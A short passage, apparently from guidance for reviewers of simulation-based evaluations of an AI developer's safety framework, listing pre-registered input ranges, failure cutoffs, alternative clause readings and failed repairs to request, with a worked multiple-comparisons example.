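- The range for each input, with its source and the date on which the analyst fixed it, and a list of the futures that the analyst discarded. A range that the analyst narrowed after seeing the first results needs an explanation.
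- The definitions of failure, with cutoffs that the analyst set before the first run. They should cover harm during research and internal use as well as after release.
- The rival codings of every ambiguous clause, with the results for each. If the framework passes only under the developer's preferred reading, the reviewer should ask the developer to write that reading into the text.
- The repairs that failed. If an analyst tries 20 useless repairs and each has an independent 5 percent chance of looking good by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will seem to work. A reviewer who sees only that one cannot tell.

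The reviewer should also pick one failed run and one narrow success, and go through both week by week with the staff who would carry out the rules. An engineer may point out that a filter that takes a day to switch on in the simulation would really take three weeks to install, and that delay could turn the narrow success into a failure.
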